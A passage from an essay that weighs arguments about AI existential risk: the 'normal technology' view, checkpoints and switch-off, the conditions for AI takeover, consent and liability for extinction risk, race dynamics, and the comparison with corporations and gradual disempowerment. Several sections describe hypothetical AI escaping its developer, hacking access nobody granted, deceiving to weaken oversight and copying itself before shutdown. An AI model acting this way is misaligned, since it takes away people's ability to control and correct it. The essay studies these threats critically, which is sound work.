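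This definition of power omits other people's resistance. A technology can increase everybody's ability to cure diseases and build bridges, but we can't infer from this who would win a conflict. So Narayanan and Kapoor also need reasons to think that humans would remain in the stronger position, and they offer two: slow adoption and ordinary methods of control.

Adoption is slow because before a new capability can change much, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organizations have to rearrange themselves around it. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which did little good. Narayanan says they needed 40 years to discover that they should reorganize the whole factory around the assembly line. In slides for an earlier talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, he noted that 40% of US adults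 used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to use familiar controls, such as auditing systems before and during use, monitoring them while they run, and building in fail-safes and circuit breakers that stop a system when it behaves strangely. They also recommend proving mathematically that software has certain properties (formal verification) and giving each program only the access its task requires (the principle of least privilege). A travel-booking system, for example, would have a spending limit and no access to payroll. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, they also consider it premature to pass safety laws against catastrophic harms from far more advanced AI, because such laws would aim at the wrong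 targets.

### Gradual change and change in kind

In reply, oliviahelens argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. Slow adoption is evidence about the institutions that adopt a technology, and much weaker evidence about what the technology will eventually do.

Suppose a firm lets an AI system set prices, a year later lets it choose suppliers, and then lets it decide whom to hire. Nobody would call any of these steps a takeover. After ten years the managers may still have the legal right to overrule the system but no longer understand the business well enough to use that right. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar concern about an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI. The writer doubts that "normal" is the right word for systems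 that could make those decisions.

Narayanan has since said in the keynote that a future in which AI systems own and run companies is "already dystopian", whether or not those systems are aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He wants policy to prevent it. So he agrees with his critics that gradual delegation could lead to an unacceptable outcome, but disagrees with them about how likely people are to stop in time. Whether people stop depends partly on competition, since a firm that keeps humans in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

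Slow adoption also protects us only from harms that depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. The same would be true of an AI system that had escaped its developer. A loss of control would probably start at the companies that build the most capable systems, and AI companies adopt AI quickly, as Anthropic's switch to code written by Claude shows.

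Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse relies instead on the balance between attack and defence. Their best example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such programs have been "superhuman" for years and anyone could download them, yet people did not lose control of the world. Defenders gained more than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. But these programs do not choose targets or try to evade the control of the people who run them, so the example is better evidence about capable tools than about capable agents.

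They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. They call government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Drug approval is precautionary but rests on ordinary legislation. Their preference makes sense for harms a society can recover from, such as most cyberattacks. Resilience is much less useful against a permanent loss of control, because people would have lost the ability to recover.

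### How their predictions have fared

The forecast of slow economic change has held up well so far. When Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson, US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but rejected their view of the risks. Narayanan adds that the number of radiologists has grown since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform them within five years.

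He also has evidence about why adoption is slow. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with small changes in the task, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, but one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time is hard to leave unsupervised on any task. Unreliability slows adoption, but an unreliable system can still be dangerous if somebody gives it access to something important anyway.

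Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. According to oliviahelens, evidence is already overturning both predictions. On forecasting, she cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity likely in mid-2027 if the trend continued. This casts doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it. On persuasion, she cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, out-argued humans in most debates. But changing someone's opinion in a debate doesn't harm them, so the study doesn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests.

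They claim more broadly that most tasks are unlike chess, where human brains were the main limit. Kasparov, the champion who lost to a computer in 1997, argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but oliviahelens says the human stopped adding anything around 2013. In his slides, Narayanan describes other limits: writing has intrinsic ones, and medical research lacks knowledge that only experiments can supply. In the keynote he added creativity, saying that AI seemed nowhere close to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, though he allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas. As evidence of growing technical creativity, oliviahelens cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. One such result doesn't settle the matter, because Narayanan expects AI to do best where a computer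 can check the answer, as it can for many mathematical proofs. His scepticism has more support in messier work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 essay that *At a glance* lists among Narayanan and Kapoor's most important, reports early evidence from two case studies.

None of these results, including the steady employment figures in 2026, shows whether people would keep control of systems far more capable than today's, which is the question that matters most here. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He doubts that self-improvement in a laboratory would lead automatically to superintelligence, because clinical trials, for instance, would still take years.

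### Whether human weakness and checkpoints decide the outcome

Some critics argue that the real danger comes from people rather than from AI itself. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this objection from interviews and opinion pieces and test it step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

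According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only when combined with human failings such as ignorance, greed, recklessness and bad regulation. On this view, we can reduce the danger by reducing those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. The argument fits well with negligence law, which already holds people liable for carelessness.

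Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human frailty is necessary for every AI disaster. Many research groups might each take a reasonable step and create a serious danger only when somebody combines their results. A defender could call combining them without enough thought a human failing too, but if every possible disaster counts as human failing, the claim becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. To know which failings matter, people would have to study the takeover scenarios that, according to the argument, they should neglect. If a superintelligence did pose an existential risk, humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly, whereas negligence law improves through a long series of accidents.

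According to the checkpoints argument, a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, but people would have many opportunities to stop it. They could decline to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons and, if all else failed, switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice such a threat and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it would depend on us, as we depend on plants for oxygen.

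That dependence might prevent extinction, at least while it lasted, but it would not guarantee that people stayed in control. Farmers depend on their cattle and take good care of them, but the cattle have no say in how the farm is run.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would help much once a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people online, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. These are real possibilities, but the argument takes superiority at persuasion and planning from the definition of superintelligence, then infers that such a system would probably get what it needs. Grace's objection applies to that inference. A system that is better than any human at hacking may still find no way into some networks, especially if defenders also have capable AI. The checkpoints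 argument is equally incomplete, because people can use a checkpoint only if they notice they have reached it and can still act.

Swoboda and colleagues find the decision not to build the system at all more promising, but people would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. Developers understand little of how their models work, and new abilities sometimes surprise them. Cooperation is also difficult, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company can stop when it sees enough reason to, but OpenAI complained about the cost of stopping, as one would expect from the paper's account of competitive pressure.

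### What has to be added to capability

For greater capability to turn into a risk of another kind, four further conditions have to be present together:

- Autonomy: the system takes long series of actions without waiting for a person to approve each one.
- Access: it can reach money, computers, laboratories, weapons or people who will act for it.
- Aims: it pursues something that conflicts with what people want, on a scale that makes taking control worth the trouble.
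- Weak oversight: people don't notice in time or can't stop it, and no other people or AI systems are strong enough to stop it for them.

The problem changes if a system can't act on its own, has only narrow goals, or is well supervised. A system that designs brilliant drugs but can only print its suggestions leaves every decision to the people who read them. In an example of Grace's, an agent that wants only to win its current timed game of chess has no reason to spend time gathering resources. She also imagines systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, with business plans and forecasts, but never consider anything outside that role. Under good oversight, a misaligned system may cause an expensive accident and then go offline, and the company's insurers and lawyers can handle the damage.

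A person can also supply the aims, as in Kokotajlo's warning about the few people who would command an obedient superintelligence.

Grace is right that capability doesn't guarantee power, but the main difficulty with the objection is that enough capability might help a system acquire some of the other things it needs. A system that is very good at hacking can obtain access that nobody gave it, and one that is very good at deception can weaken oversight from within. So the success of safeguards on today's models may not be evidence that they would work on much stronger ones.

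For now, companies decide how much autonomy and access their systems get, and a court can order a company to withdraw either. That remedy stops working once a system can keep operating after the company withdraws its access. Companies are under commercial pressure to grant more access as well as more autonomy. An assistant that can use a customer's email and bank account is worth more than one that can't, and each extension of access looks like an ordinary product improvement.

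## The moral argument about consent and harm that cannot be repaired

Most people think it is fair for a new bakery to threaten an older one, even though the older baker never agreed to it. She chose to go into business, she can compete by baking better bread, and she can find other work if her bakery fails. Suppose, however, that a company might lose control of a superintelligence and cause human extinction. The people at risk would include the company's rivals, but also a subsistence farmer who has never used a computer. He did not enter the AI market and can't compete in it, yet he would die with everyone else.

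If imposing that risk is wrong, it is more like poisoning a river than undercutting a rival's prices. It is less clear whether it also differs from poisoning a river, because governments let companies pollute a good deal without asking everyone downstream.

### Risk without consent

The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in February 2026 that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026). Russell objects that these companies are risking everyone's lives, whereas people who play Russian roulette usually risk only their own.

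In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025), a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares this with the decision by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether to release the GPT-5 model in August 2025. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. Nobody could calculate the probability of disaster, and Altman had not asked the people whose lives were at stake. Häggström thinks all these differences strengthen the developer's duty to hold back. But not knowing the probability could strengthen or weaken that duty, since an unknown risk may turn out to be negligible.

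A company could not get everyone's consent. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Häggström argues that giving every affected person this right would prevent any large engineering project, and that without the right to refuse, it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

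The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". So a system that scientists considered safe would still need public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Aguirre's complaint that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how anyone would measure its agreement. A vote in the United States, for example, would not include a farmer in Malawi.

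A critic can reply that people impose risks on each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and power stations pollute the air of people who never agreed to it. About 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, so an average American's risk of dying this way is nearly 1% over an 80-year life. For any one American, a 1% chance of dying because of AI would be about the same as the lifetime risk from traffic.

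Most people endangered by traffic also use the roads or eat food delivered by road. They elect the legislators who set speed limits and make drivers buy insurance. If each person has a 1% chance of dying on the road, those deaths happen separately, and the 99% who survive can mourn the others, sue and improve the rules. A 1% chance of human extinction gives each person the same odds of dying, but if it happens, nobody is left to do any of this.

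The comparison with cars is a good answer to the claim that companies need each person's consent, but not to the claim that they need public authorization, which drivers already have. Governments routinely give such authorization, but the main obstacle for superhuman AI is that no existing body could give it on behalf of everyone on Earth.

### Harm with nobody left to compensate

Damages for a death go to people who outlived the victim, such as a widow. After human extinction there would be no such people.

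The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the deaths of the last 1% made a bigger difference than those of the first 99%, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Hans Jonas, a philosopher of technology, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. His rule forbids such a gamble for the sake of a better future, even if the benefit is large enough to outweigh the risk in a calculation of expected deaths. Toby Ord adds a practical reason for caution in *The Precipice* (2020). People usually learn to manage a danger by surviving it, so they can't learn to manage extinction that way.

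Some philosophers doubt that we should count people who might never exist, since it is hard to say who is wronged if they don't. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths if we count only people alive today, and 10 billion if we include Bostrom's low estimate of 10^16 possible future people. He has some sympathy for counting future people but now thinks it an impractical detour, because the deaths of everyone alive are reason enough to act.

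No company could pay for the harm, even if we count only people alive today. If a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion of them, the expected toll is 82 million deaths, roughly that of the Second World War. A company worth $1 trillion that sold everything it owned could pay each person on Earth about $122. A June 2026 headline in Fortune put Anthropic's worth at $965 billion, or about $118 per person. In practice the payment would be smaller, because much of a company's value depends on the future profits investors expect, and a catastrophe would destroy that value.

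Limited liability also affects how a company behaves before any harm occurs. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so a 1% chance of killing everyone and wiping out a $1 trillion company costs them $10 billion in expectation. If they cared only about money, they would accept that risk for any gain much above $10 billion. But if each life is valued at a modest $1 million, the expected harm to everyone else is $82 trillion, more than 8,000 times as much.

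Governments often require people to buy insurance before doing something dangerous, in case they cause more harm than they can pay for. That doesn't work for superhuman AI, because no insurer could cover a loss that large, and human extinction would leave no one to pay the claim. So the threat of damages can't deter this harm, though requiring a license in advance might still prevent it.

### How much risk is too much

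For comparison, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set goals in 1986 for how much risk a nuclear plant may add to the lives of people nearby. The average neighbour's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and a similar 0.1% goal covers cancer. The goals came in a policy statement and were not binding, though the NRC notes that they influenced later regulation.

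Accidents kill very roughly one American in 2,000 each year, so the first nuclear goal works out at about one in 2 million a year. A 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about one in 1,000 a year, or 2,000 times the nuclear limit. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, whereas the 1% for AI is only an assumption.

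People also disagree about how much extinction risk they would accept in return for advanced AI. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability a person would accept, and put his own at 2% because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each product separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

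At the other extreme, counting expected deaths can justify almost anything, even when the probabilities are tiny. With some of Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, even a one in 10^30 chance of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström points out that crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, so a rule based on expected deaths would forbid people to leave home. Even at one in a million, he won't call the risk forbidden based on expected deaths alone.

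This is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on one chance in 10^30, but not much reason to dismiss a risk of 1% or 10%, which nobody would ignore in a car or an aeroplane. The harder problem is that people disagree about whether the risk is anywhere near 1%, so a great deal depends on who has to prove their case. Häggström would require developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system. A critic might answer that nobody can prove a negative, so this standard would amount to a ban.

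The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. Physicists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and three of them investigated. Their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The project had already exploded its first bomb in July 1945. The physicists could at least calculate the danger from what they knew about nuclear reactions, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

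### What delay would cost

Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now argues that refusing to build it could also be deadly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right aims might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

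At that rate, 82 million people die in about 16 months. So if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a 16-month delay would result in as many deaths as the expected toll of a 1% risk of extinction. Judged by deaths alone, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced that risk by more than one percentage point.

Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy whenever

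(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect to live 60 more years instead, the limit would fall to 33%, and with 42 years it would be under 5%.

In a fuller version of Bostrom's model, where safety research reduces the risk over time, it is often better to delay launching a superintelligence, though usually by less than ten years. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so in many versions of the model the best course is to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He adds that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by pushing research into secret or military programmes.

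The model deliberately leaves out future generations. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom emphasizes that other important factors would affect which date is best overall. He also accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence if people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90% within five years. Such treatments might come from weaker or more specialized AI, so the choice isn't necessarily between superintelligence and today's medicine.

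Building superhuman AI also differs from surgery in who consents. A heart patient agrees to an operation whose risks and benefits are the patient's own, but an AI developer would be making that choice for eight billion people at once. As Bostrom says, the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

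The people who make the decision may not weigh the risk as humanity would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. So the public gets only limited protection from the fact that executives would die in the catastrophe too. Anyone who wants a pause has to count the lives that would be lost during it, but good odds do not automatically entitle a company to gamble with other people's lives.

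### What its makers would owe a superior mind

A company that built a superintelligence might create a being with interests of its own, whereas everyone with something at stake in a price war is human. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, describes the treatment of conscious AI, particularly its moral status, as a central ethical issue. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a dog does.

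An AI system might outperform us at everything and feel nothing, so superior capability doesn't settle whether it has moral status. Philosophers have long discussed "zombies", imaginary beings that process information exactly as humans do but have no inner experience. If such beings are possible, behaviour alone can't prove that a machine is conscious. Elamrani concludes that current attempts at artificial consciousness are most likely not conscious in the human sense, though on some philosophical views they might already have a form of subjective experience.

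If a superintelligence were conscious, its makers would be somewhat like parents, except that they would also have shaped its desires and would own the computers it ran on. They would presumably owe it protection from suffering, and perhaps some say in its own future. These duties could conflict with safety. Developers want to be able to test, alter and switch off a system they don't trust, and it would be monstrous to treat a person that way. Developers can avoid the conflict by not creating such a being.

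Some people would go further and let such a being take our place. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among the ethical objections to worrying about AI risk. The idea has some appeal, since parents usually hope their children will surpass them, and a world of wiser and happier minds might be better than ours.

A smarter successor to humanity would not necessarily be wiser or happier, and if it weren't conscious, nobody would be there to enjoy what it achieved. Even a better successor would not justify killing the people who already exist, just as we don't let anyone kill a miserable person to make room for a happy one.

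A peaceful handover is harder to judge. Suppose that over many generations people had fewer children and left the world to conscious machines they admired. Nobody would have been killed or forced. Someone who cares only about total happiness might see no loss, while Jonas, who thought humanity must continue, would see a very great one.

Neither kind of succession is much like competition between firms. We let a better bakery replace a worse one because customers benefit, but a superintelligence that replaced humanity would replace the people competition is supposed to benefit.

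### Building what one believes may be lethal

In September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic, some of its remaining staff said publicly that AI might kill everyone. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) accuses them of building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction and declaring that they have no interest in stopping. The accusation goes further than the statements he quotes, one of which is that Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

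Newport is still right that their belief matters morally. The law usually treats people who knowingly take a deadly risk more harshly than people who carelessly fail to notice it. By that standard, developers who think their work could kill everyone are more to blame than developers who do the same work but think the danger is a fantasy. But a company could then escape some of the blame by keeping quiet or by persuading itself that there was no danger. A rule that applied only to companies that admitted the risk would punish them for being honest.

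Newport wants these companies to stop building one narrow type of AI agent, which has hacking tools and few safety checks, runs for long periods without supervision, and relies on a language model without its usual safeguards. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon these agents with almost no effect on expected revenue. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he expects them to do a lot of damage anyway.

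This proposal is much narrower than a ban on superintelligence, which makes it easier to adopt. However, it doesn't address the staff's stated fear of a future system that nobody knows how to align. Taking hacking tools away from an agent achieves little if a later one can write its own. The claim about revenue may hold for hacking agents, but it would not hold for long unsupervised work in general, because customers pay more for that. Newport also guesses that the companies' leaders are pursuing a kind of technological salvation, but he admits he isn't certain of their motives.

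Developers who share the fear can argue in their defense that a careful company should stay in the race because otherwise a careless one will win it. Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't alone, since competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

Häggström sees evidence of this motive in the companies' history. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Distrust of DeepMind then helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped produce Anthropic and xAI. On this account, each attempt to make the race safer added another competitor.

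The defence depends on whether joining the race lowers the overall risk. Suppose a careless company is on course to build a superintelligence with a 10% risk of extinction. A careful company enters the race, with an even chance of finishing first and a 5% risk of extinction if it does. The overall risk falls to 7.5%. But if the new competition makes both companies hurry, so that the careful company's risk rises to 8% and the careless one's to 14%, the overall risk is 11%, which is higher than the 10% if the careful company had stayed out.

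Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and that other developers can easily reuse techniques for building safe systems to build less safe ones. If he is right, a company that justifies joining the race to build superhuman AI by pointing to its safety research can make the race more dangerous through that research.

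The defence also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one company does. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, notes that many leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable. But if each company carries on because it expects the others to, that expectation helps bring superintelligence about. Häggström compares this to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betrayal but both would do better if they cooperated. He accepts that this reasoning explains the companies' behaviour but does not think it excuses them.

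The defence is most convincing when it comes from a company that would stop if its rivals stopped too. Such a company has a strong reason to support a binding agreement, because that could restrain the careless company without adding another competitor to the race.

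## Comparison with corporations and with past conquests

The companies racing to build superhuman AI are themselves a kind of artificial agent. A large corporation can design products that no individual could and outlive everyone who works for it, and it pursues profit, which only partly overlaps with what people want. Yet hardly anyone expects corporations to end humanity. Grace takes this as a sign that the usual case for existential risk from AI is missing something, because it "proves too much about corporations".

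### The case for AI risk with one word changed

Grace rewrites the case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". In this version, corporations are likely to pursue goals, because organisations that do so make more money. Their goals are likely to be bad for us, since nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals society wants. A company that cares only about revenue may do well for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm everyone. Corporations will end up controlling the future, because they are far more capable than any individual and so collect power and resources faster.

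Grace accepts that this argument points to real problems with corporations, but people don't generally think those problems could kill us all. If the same reasoning applies to corporations and superhuman AI, at least one step in the argument must be wrong or incomplete.

She mentions some possible replies. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. Corporations may also not be smart enough to take over, or coherent enough to pursue any one goal consistently. Any of these may be true, but then the argument about AI has to include it in order to apply to AI and not to corporations.

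I think that is a fair demand, and the five-premise version of the argument partly meets it. No corporation surpasses humans in every strategically useful skill, and outside authorities can correct one that misbehaves. But the premise about unintended objectives fits a tobacco company about as well as it fits a misaligned AI system, so unintended objectives alone don't lead to catastrophe. Anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has to show that it would escape whatever keeps corporations in check.

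### What keeps corporations in check

Eliezer Yudkowsky compares corporations with superintelligent AI in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page of the online reference work Arbital. He says Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because hundreds of people can work on different parts at the same time. But in 2010, when the best humans still beat computers at the board game Go, a company as large as Microsoft could have done little better at Go than let its strongest employee play, and that employee would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at it than their smartest employee.

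A simple calculation shows why adding people does so little to improve strategy. Suppose a company asks each employee for a plan and adopts the best one, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best plan scores about 115 on average with ten employees, 132 with a thousand, and 149 with a million. Even these gains depend on managers being able to tell which plan is best. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players with the help of a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, so a committee of them would probably have rejected it.

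Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, applies to corporations:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any present-day human group.
- Quality superintelligence has better thoughts than people could have, however many of them worked together.

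Corporations come closest to the collective form, since they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists probably couldn't have come up with general relativity as Einstein did, though nobody can test that. An AI system might one day combine all three forms.

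The law's ability to restrain a company depends heavily on how fast the company acts. A regulator that needs two years to bring a case can keep up with a board of directors that meets once a month, but could not keep up with a company that changed its whole strategy every few minutes.

Companies also grow clumsily. They have to hire people, train them and get them to talk to each other, and they can't improve their employees' brains. Yudkowsky says their attempts to improve themselves tend to end in bureaucracy. An AI system could run more copies of itself whenever it got more computers, and he expects those copies to cooperate perfectly. It might also rewrite the algorithms it thinks with.

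People inside a company may also refuse to go along with its plans. Yudkowsky's example of an AI system that meets no such refusal is the paperclip maximiser, from a thought experiment that Bostrom popularised. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything into paperclips, including people. Tobacco companies have done terrible harm, but their directors and staff would object to a plan that killed them too. Employees also have private interests that limit what they'll do for the firm. A manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while the shareholders would get much of the benefit.

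Finally, every corporation has to deal with other corporations of its own size, and with governments, customers and suppliers, all of which think at human speed. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system going through an intelligence explosion might leave its rivals far behind. If it thought a thousand times as fast as people do, a two-month lead over the next project would give it about 170 years' worth of thinking. It still might not get far ahead if it had to wait for factories and experiments, or if the rival project was speeding up too.

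Some of these differences are much better established than others. Developers can already copy AI systems, and those systems already do many tasks faster than people. Perfect cooperation between copies and a huge lead over all rivals are predictions. Yudkowsky also lists a paperclip maximiser's goal of killing everyone who might oppose it, but that goal is part of his example and isn't evidence about the goals real systems will have. He gives Grace the list of differences she asked for, but he doesn't establish that future AI will have all of them.

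### Corporations as the agents to worry about

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, by contrast, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argues that there is very little risk of intelligent robots taking over the world. He thinks most people overlook corporations, which are artificial agents we already live with.

Kuipers argues that a big company is a separate agent from the people in it, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He also argues that companies which fail to protect their wealth disappear, so the survivors behave as though they wanted to survive, whereas a robot might or might not have such a drive. Companies also needn't die, so they gain more from compound interest than people do. At 5% a year, a million dollars grows to about $7 million over a 40-year career and to about $17 billion over 200 years.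 Companies can use that money to influence voters, which the US Supreme Court made easier in its *Citizens United* decision of 2010.

Kuipers says that humans face "subjugation" by corporations, though he doesn't think it is inevitable. He doesn't expect extinction, since humans have subjugated chickens and dairy cows without driving them extinct. But permanent subjugation would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would.

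The Apple example also makes Yudkowsky's point about refusal less reassuring. A company can replace one person who objects, even its founder, so refusal works as a check only while the company needs the cooperation of many people, whom it can't easily replace all at once.

Kuipers wants to deal with corporations through law and social pressure. He argues that directors may consider workers, the community and the environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests, although many people believe that US law forces companies to put profit above everything else. His argument supports improving existing rules. His view that the risk from AI is small carries less weight, because he gives no argument for it and wrote years before today's AI systems existed. Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence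 is harmless or very unlikely. That seems right to me, but the two dangers would be hard to separate if AI did most of the work inside corporations.

### When AI replaces the people inside

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In the paper's account, people keep economies, governments and cultures roughly in line with their interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. But these institutions also depend on human work, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never lived without it.

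Farmers, shippers and baristas provide a cup of coffee because the customer has money, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, much less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

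Competition pushes companies to let AI make their decisions. In a hypothetical market, delivery firms whose managers check every big decision have a 90% share. Firms that let AI decide have the other 10%, and their sales grow by 10% a year relative to the rest. Their share reaches 43% after 20 years and 83% after 40, without anyone breaking the law or staging a takeover. Managers who want to keep checking decisions must either give up the checks or lose market share.

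People might not notice much wrong at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which most people get richer but gradually lose influence over the economy, and a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They also discuss Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's "production web", in which automated companies trade mainly with one another. Such companies would have no customers whose welfare they needed to protect.

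Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money to make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government living on those taxes would need its citizens less. They compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore the public. This effect isn't automatic, since Norway has remained democratic with a lot of oil money, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Governments have also depended on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces might not refuse. Relying on the state for income would therefore give it more power over people when it had less reason to listen to them.

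If this account is right, ordinary competition can itself lead to a loss of control. The harm could be permanent even if no machine had aims of its own, and a court would have trouble finding anyone to blame. Under the logic of *Brooke Group*, a firm that automates its management and passes the savings on to customers is competing as it should.

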